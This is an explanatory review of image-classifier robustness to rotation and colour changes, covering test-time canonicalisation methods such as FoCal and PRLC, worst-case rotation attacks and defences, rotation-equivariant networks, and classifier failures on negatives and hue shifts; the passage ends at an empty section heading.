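The label results describe the API as it was in 2019, and Google may have changed the model since. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for a beta version of the API, lists a roll angle for each face and the corners of each text block in reading order, which show whether the text is upside down. It lists no orientation for labels or for the whole image. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends at least 640 by 480 pixels for labelling but gives no advice on rotation or Exif tags.

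Exif orientation tags can still cause problems. In *Text Detection of Google Vision API send back rotated boundingPolies*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user onudon reported that the API returned rotated boxes around text in phone photographs. A reply recommended removing the orientation tag before the upload or correcting the rotation. Removing the tag alone may leave the picture sideways, so users should first rotate the image as the tag specifies.

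The text output can also be used to correct a picture's orientation. Open Food Facts' *Image Orientation Detection* describes how this public database of food products uses Google's text recognition on photographs of packaging. If the system detects with at least 95% confidence that the text is not upright, it proposes a rotation, which it applies after someone accepts it or, in some cases, automatically. Text is a good guide to orientation on a cereal box, but the method cannot work on a photograph that contains no text.

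### Canonicalisation and invariance

Turning a picture upright is an example of canonicalisation, which means transforming an input to a standard form before classifying it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, set out a general version that builds on work by Kaba and colleagues. Let T be a set of transformations, such as the four quarter turns, and let E be an energy, a number that is low for pictures that look normal. The canonicaliser picks the transformation that gives the lowest energy:

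h(x) = argmin over t in T of E(t(x)).

The program applies this transformation to the picture x and passes the result, x*, to the classifier.

Suppose the four positions of a dog photograph have energies of 1 (upright), 4, 3 and 5. If the photograph arrives upright, the program tries all four positions and keeps the upright one, which has the lowest energy. If it arrives sideways, the four turns produce the same pictures in a different order, and the program again keeps the upright one. The classifier receives the same picture either way, so it gives the same answer.

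In general, suppose the picture arrives as s(x), where s belongs to T. The candidates are t(s(x)) for every t in T. If T contains the inverse of each of its transformations and the combination of any two, then "first s, then t" ranges over all of T as t does. The candidates for s(x) are therefore the same pictures as the candidates for x, with the same energies, so the method selects the same picture x*. This holds for any energy function and any classifier.

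The argument for invariance assumes that a single version of the image scores best, that the search finds it, and that the transformations can be undone. A 45° rotation that cuts off the corners can't be undone, because rotating the image back doesn't restore them, so the invariance is only approximate in that case.

Invariance also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the upside-down dog had the lowest energy, the program would turn every copy of the photograph upside down, and the classifier might call all of them "seal". A canonicaliser that allows half turns may also send a handwritten 6 and a handwritten 9 to the classifier as the same digit. For the result to be correct, the chosen version must also look like the classifier's training pictures.

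### Learned canonicalisers and PRLC

Kaba and colleagues proposed learning the canonicaliser from data. One version learns the energy itself. Another uses a small network whose output shifts in step with the picture's rotation. For eight rotations in steps of 45°, the network produces eight scores, and turning the picture by 45° moves each score along by one place. The program picks the rotation with the highest score and undoes it. The canonicaliser and the classifier are trained together, solely to classify correctly.

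Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, found that turning all rotated copies of a picture to the same position is not enough when the classifier has already trained on upright photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the learned canonicaliser did this for each picture, but the positions for different pictures were spread evenly around the circle, so the classifier still received pictures at every angle.

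Their remedy, prior-regularised learned canonicalisation (PRLC), adds a training penalty that discourages the canonicaliser from turning images, since most training photographs are already upright. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the canonicaliser gives to "no turn", so it falls from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 0.05 when p is 0.95. The researchers multiplied it by 100 and added it to the classification loss. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

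| Method | Upright pictures | Average over eight rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Training with small tilts only | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Training with all angles | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| Training with the eight rotations | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Learned canonicaliser | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| PRLC | 83.4% | 82.1% |

PRLC loses 2.4 points on upright pictures and gains an average of 37 over the rotations. Mondal and colleagues attribute the loss to the canonicaliser, which they kept small and which turns some upright pictures by mistake. A test on another task, outlining objects, supports this explanation. With a very small canonicaliser, an outlining network's score on upright pictures fell from 45.6 to 35.8, but with a larger one it fell only to 44.5. The larger canonicaliser added only 0.3% to the number of weights and 7.3% to the running time when attached to Segment Anything, a very large outlining network.

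Later work removes some restrictions. In *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024), an ordinary network processes every rotated version in parallel and compares each output with a fixed reference vector, so the canonicaliser no longer needs a special design. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) uses the task network itself to choose the version. All these methods still require training for the task, and a canonicaliser trained on one dataset may not work well on another.

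### How FoCal chooses a version

FoCal (short for "foundation-model guided canonicalization"), a method by Singhal and colleagues, needs no such training. A foundation model is a large network trained on very broad data, usually from the internet. Most internet photographs are upright and in ordinary light, so a model trained on them should rate the upright version of a picture as more typical than a sideways one.

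FoCal first generates versions of the picture, for example eight rotations, and then scores each of them with one or two energies. The first comes from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. FoCal compares each version with the names of all the classes and computes

E_CLIP = α × (mean match) − β × (best match),

with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the classification tests. Suppose an upright dog matches three class names at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. The mean is 0.20 and the energy is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. If the sideways version matches at 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18, the mean is the same but the energy is 0.08, so FoCal prefers the upright version. The energy favours a strong match with one class over weak matches with several.

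This preference could cause problems under semantic shift, when the picture shows none of the classes. FoCal will still choose the version that looks most like one of them, which may make it harder for a later detector to reject the picture.

The second energy comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. FoCal adds known noise to each version of the image, has the generator predict that noise, and averages the squared error over several noise levels. The generator predicts better on kinds of pictures it saw often in training, so a small error indicates a typical picture. FoCal sums the two energies with fixed weights and sends the version with the lowest total to the classifier.

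The two energies work better together. In a test, CLIP alone chose the right rotation in 68.9% of cases, the diffusion energy alone in 82.7% and the combination in 89.5%. Because the diffusion energy takes a lot of computation, Singhal and colleagues used only CLIP, the weaker of the two, in their classification tests on ImageNet and CIFAR.

Trying every version is practical for eight rotations but not for colour, which can vary continuously. FoCal corrects colour by multiplying the red, green and blue channels by separate factors. Two numbers, u and v, set the red factor to exp(−u) and the blue factor to exp(−v), relative to green. Setting u = 1 and v = −1 multiplies red by 0.37 and blue by 2.72, which gives the picture a strong blue cast. A grid with 20 values for each number would require 400 trials.

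FoCal uses Bayesian optimisation instead. It fits a smooth surface to the energies measured so far and estimates how uncertain the surface is at each point. It then tries the point with the largest expected improvement, which is either close to a good earlier result or in a region the search has hardly explored. The colour tests began with a 3 by 3 grid and six random points, then added 20 points chosen this way, for a total of 35 trials. Contrast has only one setting and took 12 trials.

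### Results for rotation

Singhal and colleagues compared FoCal with PRLC on ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP as classifiers. They rotated the test images by random multiples of 45°.

| Classifier and correction | Upright pictures | Rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 73.3% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-50, PRLC | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-50, FoCal | 64.4% | 62.4% |
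| ViT, none | 79.4% | 58.8% |
| ViT, PRLC | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| ViT, FoCal | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| CLIP, none | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| CLIP, PRLC | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| CLIP, FoCal | 75.2% | 73.9% |

FoCal's largest advantage over PRLC on rotated pictures is 10.7 points, for the vision transformer (the paper's text gives 11.4). PRLC was at a disadvantage here because its canonicalisers had been trained on smaller datasets and never on ImageNet. On the datasets used to train them, FoCal, which has no training of its own, still led by 0.4 to 2.2 points on rotated pictures.

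FoCal makes all three classifiers worse on upright pictures because it sometimes rotates them. ResNet-50 loses 8.9 points, the vision transformer 6.7 and CLIP 1.9. The share of rotated pictures needed for the gain on them to outweigh this loss depends on the service.

The test is also easier than everyday use because FoCal chose among the same eight rotations that the researchers had applied, so one of its candidates was always level. A photograph tilted by 20° would stay at least 20° off. But for pictures with a missing Exif tag, four quarter turns are enough, and they leave the corners intact.

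Test-time augmentation, a simpler alternative to FoCal, averages the classifier's predictions over several rotated versions of the image. On rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, CLIP scored 65.4% with neither method, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with FoCal. Averaging includes the predictions for wrongly rotated versions, which FoCal discards.

Training on rotated pictures comes much closer to matching FoCal. Singhal and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on rotated pictures. It scored 72.0% when trained with rotated pictures, 72.1% with FoCal and 73.2% with both. The 0.1-point gap is too small to rank the two methods. The combined result suggests that they may complement each other, but the researchers leave a rigorous test to later work.

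### Colour, contrast and viewpoint

The researchers altered the colour and contrast of pictures from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and classified them with CLIP. FoCal raised accuracy by 9.9 points on average for colour shifts and by nearly 15 for the larger ones. For contrast, the gain was 4.1 points on average and nearly 12 for the strongest changes. Strong contrast changes can't always be undone. The most extreme setting raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 7.4. If a program then stores the picture as whole numbers from 0 to 255, the darker half of the range ends up at 0, 1 or 2.

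FoCal is less accurate at estimating the true colour of the light. The error is the angle between the true and estimated light colours, treated as directions in red, green and blue. FoCal's median error was 6.4°, compared with 1.3° for a method trained on photographs with known lighting. The grey-world rule, which assumes that the colours of a scene average out to grey, did worse than FoCal, with an error of 9.97°. FoCal looks for typical lighting, which is not perfectly neutral, and many indoor photographs are slightly yellow. A classifier may do well with such a picture even though a photographer would correct it further.

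The same procedure can choose a better viewpoint. A generator called TRELLIS builds a three-dimensional model from one picture, and FoCal picks the most typical view of it. On the hardest views of computer-generated objects, this raised accuracy from 12% to 62%. On real video frames, accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, but the researchers had picked frames for which the classifier gave the right class a probability below 30%. Almost any change is likely to help on such frames, and rotating them at random raised accuracy to 38.8%. Using one fixed view from TRELLIS raised it to 45.9%, so FoCal's choice of view added 3.6 points.

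FoCal's energy function also ranked the day version of a street scene above the night version in 91% of 2,000 computer-generated pairs, but the researchers did not measure whether using the day version improved classification.

### The cost of trying versions

FoCal transforms and scores every version of an image, so the computation grows with the number of versions. The times Singhal and colleagues report are for code they had not optimised.

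| Correction | Versions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, CLIP energy only | 8 | 0.47 |
| Contrast, CLIP energy only | 12 | 1.22 |
| Colour shift, CLIP energy only | 35 | 5.2 |
| Colour of the light, both energies | 60 | 10.3 |
| Viewpoint, both energies | 61 | 13.3 |

The researchers estimate that scoring eight rotations, with five diffusion steps for each, takes about 56 times the computation of a single CLIP classification. Scoring the rotations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Bayesian optimisation gains less from this because each new trial depends on earlier results.

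Someone also has to decide which transformations to try, and Singhal and colleagues leave open how to automate this. Multiplying each channel by a factor cannot undo a negative or a swap of red and blue, so an engineer who expects these faults has to add them to the set. Each rotation then has four colour versions, because the swap and the negative can each be applied or left out. Eight rotations make 32 candidates, and each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong version to be chosen.

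FoCal could save time by first checking whether a picture needs correcting. In a preliminary test, the researchers compared each picture's energy with the energies of its two quarter-turn rotations and classed the picture as upright if its own energy was sufficiently lower. This check was right in 95% of cases and required three energy scores instead of eight. It doesn't find the correct angle, so pictures that aren't upright still need the full search.

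### Correcting only unusual pictures

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, pointing out that an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which detectors use to reject unfamiliar pictures, can also serve as the energy. A rotated picture should be less familiar to the classifier than an upright one, so the program can search for the version with the most normal score without using a foundation model.

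Of about twenty scores compared, those based on distance worked best. They measure how far a picture lies, in the classifier's internal features, from stored training pictures. One such score, used to choose among 17 rotations, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7% on ImageNet objects that had been cut out, rotated and pasted onto other backgrounds. Averaging over 16 rotations gave 54.9%, and an energy computed from the logits gave only 48.3%. The distance score did better when it kept a rough 3 by 3 layout of the features (60.7%) than when it averaged them over the whole picture (57.8%), presumably because the layout helps show which way up the object is.

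A good detector may not be a good canonicaliser, because a detector compares different pictures against one threshold, whereas a canonicaliser ranks versions of the same picture. Lindner and colleagues found that the best settings for detection were not the best for correction, so they tuned the scores on the correction task.

The researchers also added two gates. The program searches for a better version of a picture only if the picture's score is above a threshold, and it accepts the result only if the score has improved. In tests on handwritten characters and three-dimensional shapes, the gates kept most of the accuracy on unaltered inputs and still gave a large improvement on altered ones. The improvement is smaller than when the program corrects everything, because the gates leave some altered inputs uncorrected. The researchers had no dataset with a realistic mix of normal and altered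 inputs, so they could not test how a gate would perform in a working service.

The search can take 60 evaluations per picture, which may not be worth the computation for an engineer who can retrain the classifier. On handwritten letters and digits that the researchers had rotated, sheared and rescaled, correction without gates scored 56.1%, while a network trained on characters altered in the same ways scored 82.1% without any search.

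## Training a classifier to tolerate rotation: the MIT study of worst-case angles

An engineer who can retrain a classifier doesn't have to turn each picture upright before classifying it. The usual alternative is rotation augmentation, which trains the network on randomly rotated copies of its training pictures. Researchers typically judge the result by accuracy on randomly rotated test pictures. That is a fair test for carelessly taken photographs, but a poor one when an uploader can try one angle after another to get a picture past a moderation filter.

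*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017; revised 2019), a study from MIT, measured how much the choice of rotation angle matters. It used MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the ImageNet classifier.

### A search over 775 positions

Each attack rotates a picture around its centre by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

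u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture, or 3 pixels for the small pictures and 24 for ImageNet. People still recognise the object easily within these limits.

Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 2° apart, with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each picture. The classifier gets credit for a picture only if it labels all 775 correctly. The table compares grid search with weaker attacks on networks with standard training.

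| Pictures shown to the classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random position | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Position found by following the gradient | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random positions | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst position on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a grid of rotations alone lowered accuracy to 45.0% and a grid of shifts alone lowered it to 60.4%. Combining the two lowered it further.

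The cut-off edges and black areas might explain part of the drop in accuracy, so the researchers placed each picture on a larger black canvas, where nothing was cut off, and retrained the networks on these pictures. Grid search still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%. Filling the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead of black didn't help the standard CIFAR-10 network, which scored about 5%.

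### Why grid search beats the gradient

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate how a tiny change in angle or shift affects its loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. A gradient attack starts at a random angle and shift, then repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the loss. This is the standard method for attacks that slightly alter individual pixels, and it works reliably there. But when it was used to rotate and shift ImageNet images, 200 steps left accuracy at 63.1%, almost the same as choosing a single angle and shift at random.

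Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, with large flat areas on MNIST. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops there. Suppose a classifier mislabels a dog at 14° and at −22°, and the loss also has a low peak at 3°, where the label is still correct. An attack that starts at 5° may climb to 3° and miss both errors. Grid search tests 14° and −22° regardless of the loss between them.

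A grid search is practical here because the attacker chooses only three numbers. To attack the individual pixels of a 299 by 299 colour picture, the attacker would have to choose 268,203 numbers, far too many for a grid search.

Grid search and random tries need only the classifier's answers, so they also work against an online service whose weights are secret. If a classifier mislabels a picture in a fifth of the allowed positions, an attacker making ten random tries will find an error with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. On MNIST, about one in ten of the digits the standard network classified correctly were this vulnerable. Most pictures had fewer bad positions, so the full grid found many errors that ten random tries missed.

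### Random angles and chosen angles

Random-case accuracy averages over positions, while worst-case accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every position. If one classifier mislabels every picture in 10% of its positions, and another mislabels 10% of pictures in every position but never errs on the rest, both score 90% on random positions. Against someone who can try every position, the first scores 0% and the second 90%.

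On ImageNet, rotation augmentation also helped more with random positions than with worst-case ones. Training with random positions from the allowed range raised accuracy on random positions from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Widening the training range to 40° brought accuracy under grid search to 33.9%. It rose much more on small pictures, from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST, so success on them is weak evidence about full-size photographs.

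Augmentation also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 10 points, to 66.0%, which is below the same network's accuracy on randomly moved pictures. This is probably because almost all the pictures it trained on had been moved and had black edges.

### Worst-of-ten training and voting

In worst-of-k training, the program draws k random positions for each training picture, runs the network on all of them and trains only on the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10. Each training step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, which makes training take about six times as long. Searching the full grid at every step would take hundreds of times as long.

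Voting needs no retraining. The program makes several copies of the incoming picture, rotates each by a random angle of up to 15°, shifts it by up to 5%, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If an attacker has found that the classifier labels a dog "seal" at 20°, it may still label copies at 11°, 17° and 28° "dog", because the angles that cause errors are often scattered among angles that don't. The running time grows with the number of copies.

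The table shows both defences on ImageNet.

| Training | Unaltered | Worst position on the grid | Worst position, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random positions, up to 30° | 66.0% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Random positions, up to 40° | 66.2% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 76.1% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 74.6% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

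Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy under grid search by 21 points without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Voting alone helped the standard network more than augmentation did, but it relies on the network handling the rotated copies well. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%, and on MNIST it lowered the standard network's worst-case accuracy. With both defences, the ImageNet network scored 74.9% on unaltered pictures, but an attacker could still fool it on about 18 pictures in every hundred that it would otherwise get right.

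The protection can also depend on details of the training pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated pictures with black corners scored 60% under grid search with black corners, but 41% when the corners were filled with mirrored content. Training on both kinds of corner gave 57% with black corners and 53% with mirrored ones. Networks trained to resist small changes to individual pixels had no general advantage, and on MNIST such a network scored 1.2% under grid search.

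Later work improved the training. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for changing the answer when the picture moves. In its simplest form, the network minimises

loss(f(x), y) + λ × D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x is the picture, y its label, x′ a moved copy, and D the difference between the two sets of output probabilities. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, with the same grid of 775 positions, the penalty raised worst-of-ten training from 71.2% to 77.5%, and the best variant reached 78.9%. With a single random copy per picture, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 73.5% without any search for bad positions. The researchers chose λ by its results on the test pictures, which makes these figures slightly optimistic. They also tried a grid of 7,500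 positions, which lowered accuracy only a little further, so 775 positions seem to be enough.

Testing a grid of angles still proves nothing about the angles between them. Certification methods cover those angles with a mathematical bound, usually a high-probability one, on how the classifier's answer can change across a whole range. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified rotations of up to 30° for half of the pictures in a simplified version of ImageNet. *TSS* (2020) certified correct answers under rotation for 63.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 30.4% of ImageNet pictures, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered ones.

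### Networks with rotation built in

A designer can also build rotation into the network's calculations. An ordinary convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so it detects a pattern anywhere in the picture, but only in the orientation it has learned. A rotation-equivariant network also applies rotated copies of each filter.

Features are equivariant to rotation when rotating the input changes them in a predictable way. For example, one filter might measure brightness in the top left corner of a small patch, while three rotated copies measure it in the top right, bottom right and bottom left corners. If the four filters give 5, 1, 2 and 3 on one patch, they give 3, 5, 1 and 2 after a quarter turn clockwise, which are the same values moved along by one place. The sum is 11 in both cases, so it is invariant, but it doesn't show which corner was brightest.

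Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built this into ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Their version has a sixth as many weights and, after optimisation, runs as fast as the original. It can pass the four sets of features to the final layer in order, or first convert them into values that stay the same under quarter turns. Only the conversion guarantees the same answer. Without it, 69% of answers stayed the same after quarter turns, hardly more than the 66% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. An ordinary ConvNeXt trained on images rotated by quarter turns kept 90% of its answers.

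At angles other than quarter turns, the pattern's orientation falls between those of the rotated filters. In *GMR-Conv*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several networks that had not trained on rotated pictures, using ImageNet pictures rotated in 10° steps through the full circle.

| Network | Upright | Average over all angles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-50 with rotated filters | 73.5% | 42.4% |
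| ResNet-50 with smoothed ring filters | 73.1% | 69.7% |

The researchers designed the ring filters themselves. Each filter consists of concentric rings with one weight per ring, so rotating or mirroring it leaves it unchanged. The rings overlap smoothly, which reduces the errors from fitting circles onto a square grid. Because of this symmetry, a single filter can't distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

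Networks designed to handle rotation still benefit from augmentation. In the 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, a network equivariant to quarter turns and reflections scored 16.9% on CIFAR-10 under a grid search with angles limited to 30°, and 71.6% when trained with rotation augmentation. Du and colleagues found that ring filters averaged 75.8% on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures without augmentation and 86.7% with it, while an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all angles averaged 86.2%. The specialised designs handle rotation in the plane of the picture, so they offer no guarantee when the camera moves around the object, as Singhal and colleagues point out.

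### What a rotation-invariant classifier loses

A classifier that gives the same answer at every angle cannot tell a 6 from a 9, or an arrow pointing left from one pointing up. In anatomical images, a half turn moves an organ from the left of the picture to the right. A classifier that also ignores reflections cannot tell a left hand from a right one.

Orientation is useful even where it doesn't define the class. Hölzl and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on nine image collections, including pets, aircraft, food, scenes and tissue slides, and tested them on unrotated pictures. The table gives the average accuracy.

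| Network and training | Average over nine collections |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 57.3% |
| Ordinary, trained on rotations up to 30° | 55.3% |
| Ordinary, trained on quarter turns | 49.5% |
| Equivariant, final features invariant | 62.5% |
| Equivariant, orientation kept | 67.5% |

On scenes, the invariant version scored 27.7%, 8 points below the ordinary network, while the version that kept orientation scored 38.5%. Scenes have a clear top and bottom, with sky above and ground below, which may explain the difference. The researchers also averaged the final layer's weights over the four directions in trained networks that kept orientation. This stopped the layer from using orientation, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

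*On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) argues instead that classifiers don't need to keep orientation. Its invariant networks generally matched or beat equivariant ones two to three times their size on rotation benchmarks. The tests include pictures of galaxies and satellite pictures, which have no natural upright position, so the two results may be compatible. Full invariance suits pictures taken from above better than street scenes.

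Equivariance also helps less as training data grows. In the tests by Hölzl and colleagues, its advantage shrank by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, and at that rate would disappear at roughly 267,000 pictures. When the equivariant and ordinary networks had both first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one led by 2.8 points.

An average can hide harm to particular classes. Singhal and colleagues warn that augmentation works poorly for rare classes and can harm others by making the network ignore too much. Balestriero and colleagues found such uneven effects on ImageNet, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). Their study covered cropping and colour changes, so the effect may differ in size for rotation.

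Limiting the range of angles answers much of this objection. A 6 tilted by 30° is still a 6, and a network can learn to recognise it without also labelling an upside-down 6 as a 6. Yang and colleagues proved that if no allowed movement changes the label, then with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best classifier for the worst case is also the best for ordinary pictures. Their results on photographs of house numbers, which are naturally tilted, agree with this. Worst-of-ten training with the penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 18.9% to 92.7% and ordinary accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. With limited data, the training can still lower ordinary accuracy, as the 2-point loss for 30° rotations in the table shows.

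The right range depends on where the rotations come from. A range of 30° suits tilted cameras, but a photo with a missing Exif tag may be off by 90° or 180°. If the classes include digits or arrows, the engineer should try to turn the photo upright first, because a classifier that tolerates all four orientations would confuse those classes.

### Rotation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Current classifiers still lose accuracy on rotated pictures, by amounts that depend on the test. When Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures by random multiples of 45°, uncorrected classifiers lost 10 to 24 points, and CLIP lost the least. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP on one modestly rotated version of each picture and found little or no loss. These tests are very different, so a claim that a model "tolerates rotation" means little without the angles tested.

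Broad training hasn't made these models' internal features invariant to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict the angle between two copies of a handwritten character from the features of four image encoders, including CLIP. The classifier was right 78% to 93% of the time, against 11% for chance. The features therefore retain information about orientation, which a later layer can use or discard.

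Researchers have also built rotation handling into newer kinds of network. *REViT-v2* (2026) describes a vision transformer that is equivariant to rotations and reflections and can be trained on all of ImageNet. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On 100 ImageNet classes, the adapted network's predictions were exactly invariant to quarter turns, and it outperformed the ordinary version in nearly all settings with about a third of the weights.

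These results are averages or come from fixed angles, so they don't cover angles chosen by an attacker. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measured worst-case ImageNet accuracy for several vision transformers, but under shifts instead of rotations. For attacker-chosen angles, Engstrom and colleagues' 56.5% with ResNet-50 is still a useful reference, although it applies to an older network and to rotations of no more than 30°. An operator who expects such attacks should run the same grid search on the actual classifier, which takes 775 classifications per test picture.

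## Negatives and shifted hues: what colour changes do to classifiers

Unlike a rotation, a colour change leaves every outline in a photograph in place. People can usually name the objects in a negative or a recoloured photograph, but classifiers often can't. Most of the research covers negatives and hue shifts. A hue shift moves all the colours in a picture by the same amount around the colour wheel.

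### Photographic negatives

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on normal pictures and tested them on negatives. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German road signs in 43 classes.

| Training pictures | Normal test pictures | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 34.7% |
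| MNIST with shifted and mirrored copies | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shallowest network | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, deepest network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Road signs in colour | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Road signs in greyscale | 98.1% | 12.3% |

Ten people who sorted the road signs scored 98.5% on normal colour pictures and 97.3% on their negatives. They had a chart with an example of each class, but didn't know that the test would include negatives.

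The researchers attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to the variety of its pictures. Birds come in many colours, so the network learns to rely less on any one of them, whereas road signs of one class all look much alike. The greyscale signs have no hue, so reversing light and dark alone is enough to cause the failure. Shifting and mirroring the training digits made the results on negatives worse each time the researchers repeated the experiment.

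Fine-tuning a trained network on negatives raised its accuracy on negatives but lowered it on normal pictures. Networks trained only on negatives also did poorly on normal pictures. Neither test mixed the two kinds of picture during training, which is the usual form of augmentation.

### Hue shifts and a search of a thousand tries

The HSV colour space describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.

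The reddish pixel (200, 60, 40) has a value of 200 and a saturation of (200 − 40)/200 = 0.8. Because red is its largest channel, its hue is 60° × (green − blue) / (largest − smallest) = 60° × 20/160 = 7.5°. Shifting the hue by 120° to 127.5°, with saturation and value unchanged, turns the pixel into (40, 200, 60), a strong green.

A negative shifts every hue by 180° and reverses light and dark. Swapping the red and blue channels instead changes a hue h to 240° − h, which leaves pure green unchanged.

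Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, searched for colour shifts that would fool a classifier. With hue and saturation both on a scale from 0 to 1, each try changes the whole picture by

h′ = (h + δh) mod 1
s′ = s + δs, cut off at 0 and 1,

and leaves the value alone. The program draws δh and δs at random. It starts with δs at zero and widens its range with each try, up to ±1, so that it finds mild changes first. It stops when the classifier's answer changes or after 1,000 tries.

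On CIFAR-10, the search cut the accuracy of VGG16, an older convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, which changes only the hue, was enough to cause misclassification for more than 14% of the pictures. The accuracy of a network trained to resist small changes to individual pixels fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

Part of this damage may come from lost detail. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Le and Kayal, 2020) points out that capping saturation at 1 distorts the structure of a picture. For example, if two neighbouring areas have saturations of 0.75 and 0.95, adding 0.3 sets both to 1, and the boundary between them may disappear.

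The search also finds the worst of many shifts, and the average shift does much less harm. Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures with hue shifts all around the colour wheel (*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, 2023). The network's average accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 93.7% on the original pictures.

### Why a network depends on colour

Each filter in a network's first layer multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate weights and adds the results. Suppose a filter detects vertical edges by subtracting the red on the right from the red on the left. At a boundary between (200, 60, 40) on the left and (40, 60, 200) on the right, it gives 200 − 40 = 160. Swapping red and blue, or turning the image into a colour negative, changes the result to −160. Many networks then replace values below zero with zero, so this filter no longer detects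 the edge. A filter that adds all three channels before subtracting would miss the edge even in the original image, because both sides add up to 300.

Le and Kayal tested this limit with small patches that contained either random noise or an edge in random colours. A single artificial neuron trained to tell the two apart did no better than chance. A small network with three filters and an output layer reached 99.9% accuracy. In a trained VGG16, the best first-layer neurons were about 56% accurate, and the best third-layer neurons were 87% to 98% accurate, depending on the angle of the edge. Networks can therefore detect edges of any colour, but only by combining several filters.

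Colour can also be real evidence of the class, although it is irrelevant to some labels, such as a car's model. Colour separates ripe fruit from unripe, and doctors treat uneven colour in a skin lesion as a warning sign. A hue shift of 120° can turn a ripe tomato green, which may change the correct label, just as a half turn changes a 6 into a 9.

Networks may learn to rely on colour whether or not it helps to identify the class. Lengyel and colleagues found that hue shifts lowered average accuracy from 66.8% to 13.4% on 102 kinds of flower and from 76.5% to 55.6% on car models. Some of the loss on flowers is unavoidable, because a purple-blue colour helps to distinguish monkshood from snapdragon. The loss on cars probably reflects the paint colours in the training set.

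### Colour augmentation

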